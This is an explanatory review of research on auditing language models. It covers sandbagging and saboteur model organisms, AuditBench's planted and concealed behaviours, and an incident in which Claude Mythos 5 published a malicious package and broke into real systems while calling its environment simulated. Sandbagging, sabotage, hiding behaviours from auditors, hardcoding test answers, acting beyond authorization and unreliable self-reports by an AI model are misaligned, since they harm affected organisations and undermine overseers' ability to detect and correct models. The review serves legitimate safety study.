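The team lost mainly because it relied on the wrong evidence. It read transcripts for suspicious mistakes and tried different prompts to see whether scores improved, but both methods also cast suspicion on benign models. The best evidence came from deception probes, simple classifiers that score activations as honest or deceptive. The probes gave Cedar high scores on many tasks, but they also raised false alarms on other models. The team gave them little weight because of these false alarms and because it couldn't confirm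 that the probes detected deception.

The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It trained them on a single correct answer to a task and checked whether their scores on that task jumped. Cedar's did, so the team raised Cedar's rating to 96%. It also lowered one benign model's rating to 49%, which counted as correct. However, another benign model gained 10 percentage points on a science test, so a jump alone doesn't prove sandbagging. The team didn't have time to try the method on the hacking exercises and lowered Oak's rating to 49%, which made the team's only earlier correct verdict wrong. It ended with two of the five models right, about as many as coin tosses would get.

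Some methods looked better once the researchers knew the answers. Training Oak on one solved hacking exercise raised its hacking score by 35 points, which would probably have revealed that it was holding back. But the password restored only 13 points, so an auditor would have greatly overestimated how much ability Oak was hiding.

The researchers also added random noise to the models' weights to see whether this would disrupt the sandbagging. At the best noise level, accuracy rose by an average of about 9% on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 4% on tasks where it wasn't. The difference was too inconsistent to rely on. Probes trained on examples of sandbagging did about as well as the deception probes.

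The researchers used SAEs and found that features for programming errors, hedging and refusal were among the most active in the two sandbaggers. But when they ran the same tests on the unmodified Llama model, its most active feature was also about refusing a request. Taylor and colleagues are still divided over how much SAEs would have helped the blue team. They also warn that a method's success when the answers are already known is not strong evidence that it would have won the game.

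### Saboteurs that didn't hide

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested an easier case. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but didn't train them to evade an audit. They added two benign versions for comparison.

An automated agent tested the models and produced about 2,100 transcripts, with scores and a summary report for each model. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He got all five right, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two benign models.

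Bowman identified every saboteur without accusing any benign model, but the evidence from individual transcripts was less clear-cut. He missed some incriminating behavior. For instance, when given the words "The next time I'm deployed," one saboteur continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors into Anthropic's code. The benign models also did some suspicious things. One of them, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false and misleading report. Bowman looked for further signs of sabotage in these models but couldn't confirm any.

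Reading the transcripts was decisive, since the agent's summaries and average scores had exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The saboteurs were also fairly easy to catch, because they sometimes stated their intentions in their private reasoning and they sabotaged some coding tasks that had nothing to do with Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch.

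### A verdict on a model does not explain an output

The table gives the results of all three games. For the first game, it lists the hours each team spent before discovering the biases, or its total hours if it never discovered them. For the other two, it lists the hours allowed. A rating above 50% counts as an accusation.

| Audit | Access | Person-hours | Flawed models caught | Benign models accused |
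|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, fastest team | Weights, data, SAEs | 1.5 | 1 of 1 | None included |
| Same game, other SAE team | Weights, data, SAEs | 31 | 1 of 1 | None included |
| Same game, team without SAEs | Weights, data | 10 | 1 of 1 | None included |
| Same game, outside team | Prompts only | 70+ | 0 of 1 | None included |
| Taylor and colleagues, practice round | Transcripts, prompts | 40 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
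| Main round, before training | Also activations | 160 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Main round, after training | Also training | 80 more | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Automated audit's reports and transcripts | 2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

All of these verdicts are about whole models, but the refused loan applicant wants to know about one output. Even the poem question in the first game was about a recurring habit. The successful teams had found the invented documents before the organizers told them about the poems, so they could use the documents to explain the habit without showing that the hidden objective had produced any particular verse. In the trace of the soup recipe, only a weak path led from the bias features to "Chocolate", but a team that attributed the chocolate to the hidden objective would still have received credit.

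On a difficult science test, Cedar answered 37% of the questions correctly while sandbagging and 45% with the password. If the password didn't cause any new mistakes, sandbagging explains only 8 of every 63 wrong answers, or about one in eight. An auditor who knew that Cedar was sandbagging would therefore usually be wrong to blame sandbagging for a particular mistake on that test.

The same problem arises with the benign monitor's false report. An auditor would probably have called the same report sabotage if one of the saboteurs had written it, because the auditor would have had a different opinion of the model.

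Researchers could design a game to test whether auditors can explain single outputs. Since the password shows how Cedar answers when it isn't holding back, a red team could give auditors a mix of Cedar's wrong answers and ask which ones were due to sandbagging. The red team would have to run each question several times, because a model's answers can vary by chance.

### Why the games don't give a failure rate

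Catching three saboteurs out of three sounds reassuring, but it says little about how often an auditor would miss one. If the chance of missing a saboteur is m, and the three cases are independent, the chance of catching all three is

(1 − m)³

If m = 0.63, the chance of catching every saboteur is still about 5%. Bowman's result therefore can't rule out, at the 95% confidence level, that such an audit would miss more than half of all saboteurs. To show that the miss rate is below 5%, an auditor would have to catch 59 saboteurs in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The evidence on false alarms is even weaker, because there were only two benign models. An auditor who wrongly accused 75% of benign models would still clear both of them about 6% of the time.

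In the first game, one of the four teams failed. Treating the teams as four equal trials gives a 95% confidence interval of under 1% to about 81% for the failure rate. Even this interval understates the uncertainty, because the teams differed in access, size and time. They also all audited the same model, so their results can't show how often auditors would find a different objective. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between the teams.

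Combining the games wouldn't help much, because an average would mostly reflect which models the researchers had decided to build. These calculations treat the models as random examples of what auditors will meet in practice, but researchers built them for a purpose. One red team was trying to defeat the auditors, while the saboteurs' developers were not. The models are also closely related, since all four sandbaggers came from the same version of Llama and all three saboteurs from the same version of Sonnet.

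More trials would help, but they are expensive, and a team that has learned the answer can't audit the same model blind again. Taylor and colleagues had only one blue team and say they can't estimate detection rates. They value such games for exposing weaknesses in auditing methods, and a few models can be enough for that. With Yew, for example, a careful team became 95% confident that a harmless model was sandbagging.

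Flawed models were also far more common in these games than they may be in practice. The first game had no benign models, and flawed models made up 40% of those in the sandbagging game and 60% in the saboteur game. Suppose only one model in 100 is flawed, and an audit catches every flawed model but also flags one benign model in ten. Out of 100 models, it would flag about 11, and about ten of those would be benign.

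## Automated auditors and their success rates

Unlike a human team, an AI agent can start each audit with no memory of the last one, so researchers can repeat the same audit many times and count the successes. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran more than 11,000 audits this way in *AuditBench*, using 56 models that each had one planted behavior.

### How AuditBench works

All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Together they cover 14 behaviors. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in certain circumstances. For example, one makes the model subtly favor Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another makes it give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

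Each behavior has four models, because the researchers used two methods to plant it and two to train the models to hide it. Transcript-trained models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Document-trained models learned from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had behaved this way. Many models then confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them to stop. In the milder version of this training, the models imitated answers from which another model had removed the confession. The stronger version also penalized the original confessions. In a March 2026 blog post, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that document-trained models confessed about 51% of the time before this training, and transcript-trained ones about 9%. The stronger version cut these rates to about 2% and 1%.

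The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always talk to the target and set the target's system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 settings it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to reduce its findings to ten guesses. Another language model counted the audit as a success if any of the ten described the planted behavior. The agent audited every model 16 times in every setting.

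### Which tools helped

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits when it could only talk to the target (the blog post gives about 37%). Most of the extra tools that needed no access to the model's internals took the target out of its assistant role. The agent could prefill the target's reply, as the human auditors had done, have the target write the user's next message (user sampling), or have it continue plain text outside any conversation (text completion). These tools didn't help until the researchers automated them by having a second model write a varied set of prompts, run them all on the target and give the agent the results.

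| Tool added to conversation | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, not automated | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best result depended heavily on how the models were trained. Automated text completion succeeded in more than 80% of audits of document-trained models, which had learned their behavior by predicting the same kind of text. On transcript-trained models with the stronger training against confessing, nine of the 12 tools did worse than conversation alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

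Five settings used the target model's internals. Two of them added a steering vector to its activations, one for honesty and one derived from replies that begin with a confession. The others gave the agent SAE features, logit lens readouts or answers from an activation oracle. On document-trained models with the milder training, these five settings averaged 46.9%, against 40.2% for conversation alone. Honesty steering scored 11 points below conversation alone, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. Most of that gain probably came from the oracles and the confession-based steering, because the SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

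The gains nearly disappeared on transcript-trained models with the milder training, where the five averaged 34.4%, compared with 33.5% for conversation alone. After the stronger training, the five did three or four points worse than conversation alone on both types of model.

The internal tools look much better in one case that Sheshadri and colleagues describe in detail. A document-trained model with the milder training expresses skepticism about regulation when someone mentions a specific AI law. With conversation alone, the agent found this bias in one of 16 audits. With SAEs, it found the bias in eight, after seeing features for AI governance and criticism of government and questioning the model about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 audits with an activation oracle and in 15 with automated prefilling or text completion. But this was one of 12 models on which the researchers had refined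 their tools, so these success rates may overstate how well all the tools work.

None of the internal tools helped with the model that favors Anthropic researchers. With automated user sampling, the auditing agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. The target model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. The SAE, logit lens and oracle readouts came from 50 generic prompts, which probably contained nothing that would trigger the behavior. Someone auditing a loan refusal would at least know which prompt to examine.

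### Why good evidence often didn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by having a language model judge whether a tool's output contained information that would identify the behavior. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's results, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the gap comes from agents using their tools poorly or not at all. In two-thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents had prefilling, they often started the target's reply with words the target would probably have written anyway, which does little to change the reply.

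Tools can also distract the agent. Petri's 50 saved transcripts mostly covered high-stakes opportunities for sabotage. Agents that read the transcript summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of those agents used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. The transcripts helped the agent detect one behavior, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17. But for a model that withholds information to protect animals, the count fell from 60 to 37. Honesty steering was worse because the steered models often claimed flaws they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

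Even an agent that sees the right evidence may not interpret it correctly. One model writes code that passes a set of tests by hardcoding the expected answers. The SAE showed a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is a good clue, but agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this outright, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

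Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may narrow the gap, and agents much stronger than Haiku 4.5 now exist.

### What ten guesses do to the success rate

The agent gets ten guesses and loses nothing for the wrong ones. If each guess had the same independent chance p of being right, the success rate would be

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

If the ten guesses were independent and equally likely to be right, a 58% success rate would require each guess to be right only about 8% of the time, and a 35.5% rate about 4%. Real guesses aren't independent, and the agent's top guess is probably better than its tenth, but a successful audit can still contain nine false accusations. The agent didn't know the list of 14 behaviors. If it had, it could have succeeded 71% of the time by naming ten at random, without talking to the model.

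Every target had a planted behavior, so the success rates don't measure false alarms. The rates also depend heavily on which behaviors the researchers chose. A list with more flattery and fewer secret loyalties would have given a higher rate. Audits of the same behavior tend to succeed or fail together, as the counts of 60 and 17 out of 64 suggest. Chance could therefore move a rate by more than the roughly three points in either direction expected if the 896 audits in each setting were independent. Comparisons between tools are more reliable because the researchers tested every tool on the same models.

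A long list of guesses is even less useful for explaining a single output. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) expect that a leading model can nearly always include a roughly correct explanation of a strange output among 10 to 100 guesses. They tested this on four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used NLAs, which describe activations in words. Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 received a description of the behavior but no internal readouts. In all four cases, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses at least six times out of ten. In the case where a model reported 491 after a tool returned 492, the first guess was right every time. Opus 4.1 also explained the unexpected Russian replies correctly on its first guess nine times out of ten, so the NLA may have been less necessary there than it seemed. However, Karvonen and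 colleagues knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, and an investigator has to decide which details to mention without knowing the cause.

If plausible guesses are this easy to produce, the hard part is choosing among them. The rest of their study, published in August 2026, tests whether internal tools help with that choice.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict how the model would respond to a changed input, such as a loan file with a different postcode. To find enough cases, they built an automated pipeline called CHIVE, which runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behavior and then edits the prompt, typically 10 to 15 times, to find the cause. One prompt had Gemma 3 27B explain a function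 called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it wrongly said the numbers would stop at or near "max", when the code adds "min" afterwards. When Claude changed only the parameter names, to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in just one of 30 responses, so Gemma had relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

Each edit becomes a claim that it would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, the researchers kept only edits that had moved the rate by at least 50 points, which make the claim true, or by at most 15, which make it false. They also removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results that didn't reproduce, leaving 1,294 claims about Gemma. The false claims are not obviously false, because the investigator had thought those edits worth trying.

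A predictor then read the original prompt, one response and the claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also make up to five requests to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. The score, AUROC, is the chance that the predictor gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking.

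| Predictor | No tool | Activation oracle | NLA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini clearly worse. To try to change this result, the researchers varied the number of requests and the number of tokens per request, and left Claude Fable 5 running overnight to improve the prompts and settings. They also repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and on a reasoning model. The tools still gave no benefit. This makes it harder to attribute AuditBench's weak results for internal tools entirely to a weak agent.

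### Why the readouts didn't help

The tools affected the predictors' answers. The NLA changed Opus 4.8's yes-or-no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to "the edit won't matter". Accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

In one case, Gemma looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc" although the user hadn't named one. It had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions at that point were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly answered that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, the predictor had found that the name appeared nowhere else and leaned towards the right answer.

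The descriptions nearly always covered both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but hardly ever connected the two. In one analysis, only three of 479 true claims had their causal link spelled out in the NLA outputs that the predictor retrieved. Vaguer hints were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the predictor's own estimate raised the score by only 0.001. Most of their content was already visible in the transcript.

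### How far this result reaches

This is the closest of these tests to checking an explanation of a single decision, but its answers describe how often a behavior occurs over 30 responses, not why the model gave one particular response. It also leaves out close cases, even when the difference would matter to the applicant. If the bank's model refuses an applicant in 55% of runs, and changing the postcode lowers that to 30%, the 25-point drop is too large to count as no effect and too small to count as a change.

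Karvonen and colleagues let the predictors read the model's activations but not change them or the prompt, because editing the prompt would have given away the answer and editing the activations would have nearly done so. This ruled out changing a representation and watching the output, which has produced the most convincing evidence from readouts. Nobody knows how high a perfect reader of activations could score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

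All three tools describe activations. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that causal links may be recoverable only from the model's weights or circuits. The edges of an attribution graph are such links, but agents had no attribution graphs in this study or in any of AuditBench's 13 settings. The poor results for internal tools are therefore not evidence that graphs would fail. An agent with a graph would still have to work out whether a path from the postcode is strong enough for an edit to change the answer, and it could still follow the wrong clue.

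An auditor can look for causes in the prompt cheaply by editing it. A complete CHIVE investigation cost about $1.90 in Opus fees, excluding the cost of running the model under study. A bank could afford that for every disputed refusal. Tools that examine the model's internals would be more useful for causes an auditor can't cleanly edit out of the prompt, such as unspoken test awareness, but she would then have no known answer to check the results against. Karvonen and colleagues regard failure on the checkable cases as a bad sign for the others.

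Researchers also trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own answers. In one test, the prompt contained a post about a personal dispute and the user's opinion about who was at fault. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said that removing the opinion would change its answer. After training, it recognized 82% of the cases where this was true and wrongly predicted a change in 9% of the others. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B still predicted a change too rarely after training. It recognized only 11% of the cases where its answer would change, though it never wrongly predicted a change.

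But a model can predict its own behavior well without observing its own computation. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about one of them, the other predicted that model's behavior as well as the model itself did. If the bank trained its model to say whether a postcode had mattered, the answer might be accurate, but it would be closer to a well-informed outsider's prediction than to a report of the model's computation.

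### Planted flaws and natural ones

Internal tools helped in some audits of models with planted flaws, including the one in which agents used an NLA to investigate a model that secretly pleased its graders. They added nothing in CHIVE, where the behaviors had arisen in ordinary training. Karvonen and colleagues think the main reason is that planted flaws stand out. If a model has learned to hide a secret word, an auditor can look for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the prompt. In a natural case, the cause is usually something in the prompt, along with everything else the model has just read. A hidden inference about an applicant's ethnicity would fall in between, since the file may not mention ethnicity but the model might infer it for every applicant.

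*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) had already shown that extra training on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in a model's activations, and that simple tools can identify the subject from those biases. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their own models easier to audit than models whose flaws developed more gradually.

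The training method can affect an auditor's success even when the resulting behavior is equally common. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirks using activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens.

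In most comparisons, the easiest model to read was substantially easier than the hardest, and the ranking of training methods depended on the quirk, the tool and the base model. The most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into the model's original training data instead of adding it at the end, often produced models that were harder to read. Models that learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers were generally much harder still. All of these models had only about a billion parameters, so the size of the differences may not carry over to larger models. Still, the differences make it risky to apply AuditBench's success rates to a bank's model, because nobody deliberately trained its flaws into it.

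Comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning may show more directly what the extra training changed. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap made this comparison for models with backdoors (behavior that a particular trigger sets off), models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, and models that had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. They used it to find neurons behind the trained behavior and build auditing methods that work from the weights. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned in the original training, which makes the changes easier to interpret.

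A bank that fine-tunes an open model on its own loan files would have both the original and the tuned version, so it could make the same comparison. It might find that training had strengthened neurons for certain districts, which would be a good reason to investigate. The comparison would probably miss a flaw that was already in the model when the bank downloaded it.

A different method, also from November, has worked on both planted and natural behaviors. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model on blatant examples of a suspected behavior while changing only a small share of its weights. A model that already has the hidden behavior should start showing it more easily than one that has to learn it from scratch.

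They first tried this on five models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish these models from harmless ones, but limited training distinguished all five. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary Qwen3-14B they were based on. Kane and colleagues had selected these seven because they showed their planted behavior clearly.

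For the natural case, Kane and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which on certain prompts claims to have run code that it hasn't run. An earlier search by other researchers had found such prompts, but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adjustable weights, false claims about code reached 64% of the level reached when all of those weights could be trained. The other two behaviors stayed at zero. These results match the earlier search, although false claims about code might also just be easier to learn than angry outbursts. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit, and an auditor can use it only after thinking of a behavior to test.

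## Investigations of what a model did in real incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its security tests and found that three of its models had broken into the systems of real organizations. Nobody had planted this behavior, so no red team could tell the investigators whether their explanation was right. The investigators also had to explain specific actions in individual transcripts, much as someone auditing a loan refusal would have to explain that one decision.

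The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. Its task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, 15 outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. The run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, and for most of it the model described the internet as a simulation in its chain of thought.

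### The explanation Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic took these statements at face value in its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026). It wrote that Claude believed the package registry was part of the simulation, and it judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend.

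The same account contained a reason for doubt. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if this were the real internet. It then dismissed this concern because it didn't recognize the authorities that had issued the security certificates and the system clocks showed 2026, although the certificates were genuine and the year was in fact 2026.

By the end of August, Anthropic was treating what the models had known as an open question (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). On September 9, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it withdrew its July explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed." A bank that copied the model's paragraph about debt ratios into the refusal letter would make the same mistake of relying only on the model's own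 account.

The new explanation combines biased reasoning, in which the model reads evidence selectively to justify continuing, with recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm. The researchers reached this explanation by reading the chain of thought, questioning the model, applying interpretability tools and rerunning edited versions of the transcript.

### Asking the model about its situation

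The researchers first checked whether Mythos 5 could have read the evidence correctly. They showed each tool output from the run (the text returned after an action) to separate instances of the model, without any of the earlier context. These instances judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. In the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly described the output as real only three times, or for about 1% of its actions. It had described the output as part of the simulation 72% of the time and did not address whether it was real the other 27%.

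The gap between 79% and 1% somewhat overstates the bias. The separate instances had to answer a question that Mythos 5 was free to ignore, and they didn't know the prompt had ruled out internet access. A model that knew this should start out fairly sure it is in a simulation.

But it shouldn't stay sure for long. Suppose it starts out 99% sure, and each output is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After *n* outputs, the odds that the internet is real are

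odds = (1/99) × 2ⁿ

After ten outputs, the odds are about 10 to 1 that the environment is real. This estimate is too high because it treats the outputs as independent, and a simulator that can fake one website can probably fake another. Still, Mythos 5 saw hundreds of outputs and never ran a systematic test.

The researchers also cut the transcript at many points, inserted a question about whether the model's actions might affect real systems, and recorded its answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged a possible real-world impact about 88% of the time. This rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. The rate then rose to about 40% after a compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long transcript with a summary. So the answers seem to have depended on how the history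 was written down as well as on what had happened.

Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers, and in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't see. When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It took the admission back in 56% of these cases, and stopped or scaled down what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it had put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1 or 2%.

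Anthropic points out that when two answers contradict each other, at least one of them can't be an honest report of what the model believes. But the contradiction doesn't show that the model was hiding a settled belief, because it may have had none and put together a new answer each time. The researchers found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

### Changing the evidence and running the model again

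Resampling doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. The researchers pick a point in the transcript, run the model from there many times, and count how often it takes a certain action. Then they edit something that came before that point and count again. The effect of the edit is

effect = share of edited reruns with the action − share of unedited reruns with the action

Results vary by chance from run to run, but the edit is the only systematic difference between the two sets. With enough reruns, any clear difference in results must come from the edit.

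Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 transcript from two points. At action 58 the model was exploring the systems it could reach, and at action 67 it was about to commit to the malicious package. The researchers added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate details, or signs that it was fake. At action 67, Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real much more often when it saw signs of a real internet, with the share of reruns rising from about 11% to 88%. But it went on to act outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns whichever signs it saw. At action 58 it did so in roughly 74 to 89% of reruns, and again the signs made no clear difference. In one rerun, the model noted that the package index looked either real or like a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless".

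The researchers then added an unambiguous line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. With this line added, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it searched for a simulated way to upload it.

Together, these two results best fit a model that carries on unless it is certain its targets are real, which is reckless but doesn't require a secret belief that the internet was real. If Mythos 5 had known all along that its targets were real and hadn't cared, the notice should have made little difference. If suspicion had been enough to make it stop, it should have stopped at the weaker signs.

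A warning also worked less often the more the model had done since reading it. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing Mythos 5 had read, it stopped immediately in 90% of reruns. When it had taken one turn since the reminder, it stopped in 55%, and after three turns, in 40%. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that this momentum also affected how the model interpreted new evidence.

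### What resampling can establish about a cause

Resampling gives good evidence about what changes a model's behavior from a given point onwards. It is less informative about a single past run, because the model might have acted differently by chance.

Suppose the bank's model refuses the applicant in 80 of 100 reruns, and in 50 of 100 after the auditor changes the postcode. The postcode clearly matters. To see whether it mattered in the refusal the applicant received, imagine pairing the runs so that the two runs in each pair use the same random numbers. At least 30 of the 80 refusals must turn into approvals, since only 50 refusals are left. At most 50 can, since the edited runs contain only 50 approvals. The chance that this particular refusal depended on the postcode is therefore somewhere between

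30/80 ≈ 38% and 50/80 ≈ 63%

More reruns won't narrow this range. Actually pairing the runs wouldn't settle the question either, because the result would depend on how the software turns random numbers into tokens.

The range narrows to a single value when an edit brings the rate down to zero, because every run would then have turned out differently. So with the unambiguous notice in place, Mythos 5 would very probably not have published the package the way it did in the original incident. The reminder three turns earlier stopped only 40% of reruns, so nobody can tell whether it would have stopped the original run.

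Even an edit that prevents the action every time shows only what would have stopped it, not why the model took it. The absence of a notice is not why Mythos 5 attacked, just as the absence of a rule against using postcodes is not why a bank's model uses them. Resampling also doesn't reveal the steps inside the model between the evidence and the action, and an auditor can't use it to remove a consideration that isn't in the text.

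A rerun that starts late in a transcript keeps everything the model has already done, so some of the misbehavior may simply continue earlier misbehavior. In the longer reruns, another Claude model had to invent the tool outputs, which may not have been realistic. A language model also graded most of the results. Anthropic is therefore more confident in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

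### What the internal readings added

Anthropic used two tools to look for a mismatch between what Mythos 5 wrote and its internal state. The NLA describes an activation in words, and the template lens scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word.

Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of them (19%), the NLA's descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text suggested this. In sentences that called the environment simulated, the template lens showed raised scores for words like "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences. Both results suggest that the model had doubts it didn't express.

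Anthropic calls this evidence "inconclusive on their own but weakly suggestive", which seems about right. If the matched sentences are a fair baseline, about seven in ten of the uncertainty readings (8.2 out of 11.6) would have appeared anyway, so an auditor learns very little about a particular sentence by finding one there.

The NLA result has no such baseline. It also depends partly on the word "real", which is ambiguous. In one example, Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, but the NLA described a real one as having loaded. "Real" could mean that Mythos 5 believed the page was on the internet, or only that the page worked and had the expected fields.

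The researchers also applied the NLA to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of them (4%), the descriptions repeatedly indicated that the model was rationalizing, for example by "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic suggests that this may also have an innocent explanation, since the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated and the NLA may simply have described that text.

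The researchers say they trust the chain of thought and the follow-up answers more than their other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. They have more doubts about resampling and the internal tools, which are sensitive to details of the setup and leave more room for interpretation. But experience reading chains of thought didn't prevent the July mistake, and the strongest evidence against the July explanation came from the edited transcripts and the outputs shown in isolation.

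Anthropic doesn't list attribution graphs among its methods or say why it left them out, although it had used one to explain a single wrong number from Claude Opus 4.6. Each graph explains only one token, so the researchers would first have had to decide which token in nearly 1,900 actions contained the decision to attack. The assessment describes what influenced Mythos 5 and what it may have represented, but doesn't trace the steps from one to the other.

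### Two other models with different reasons

The second model was an internal research model that Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5. Its practice target shut down partway through the task, and the model searched for it on the open internet. The model used roughly 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether that internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Its reading of the evidence was also biased, though less than the first model's. It interpreted 31% of the evidence from this period as a sign that the internet was real, while a separate instance interpreted 66% that way.

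After breaking into another organization's system, this model recognized the name of a real company and stopped. Anthropic cited this in July as a reason for cautious optimism about its newer models. But when the researchers reran the transcript from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might still have stopped later, but its restraint was much less dependable than it appeared in the original transcript.

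The reruns also showed what the model's restraint depended on. The model never backed off when the researchers replaced the real company name with a fictitious one, and it always backed off when they inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the target was real. Inserting a neutral sentence raised the rate of backing off to 14%, so an auditor who tests an inserted thought needs a neutral one for comparison. In another test, the researchers gave the model a command for ending a broken task without penalty. In every rerun, the model used the command within four turns of discovering that its target was down.

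Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It knew that the company was real. When asked, it said so 89% of the time, but it also said 75% of the time that it had authorization. The researchers tested the two beliefs separately:

| Edit to the transcript | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real site |
|---|---|
| None | about 69% |
| Registration record of a years-old business | about 67% |
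| Banner stating that access is not permitted | about 23% |
| Note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Most of the remaining 23% only read pages or data. More evidence that the company was real made no difference, but evidence that the attack was unauthorized made a large difference. This is probably the clearest causal result in the assessment, because the two edits distinguish between explanations that otherwise predict the same behavior. A bank could run a similar test if it could find one edit that changes only what a postcode implies about house prices and another that changes only what it implies about ethnicity.

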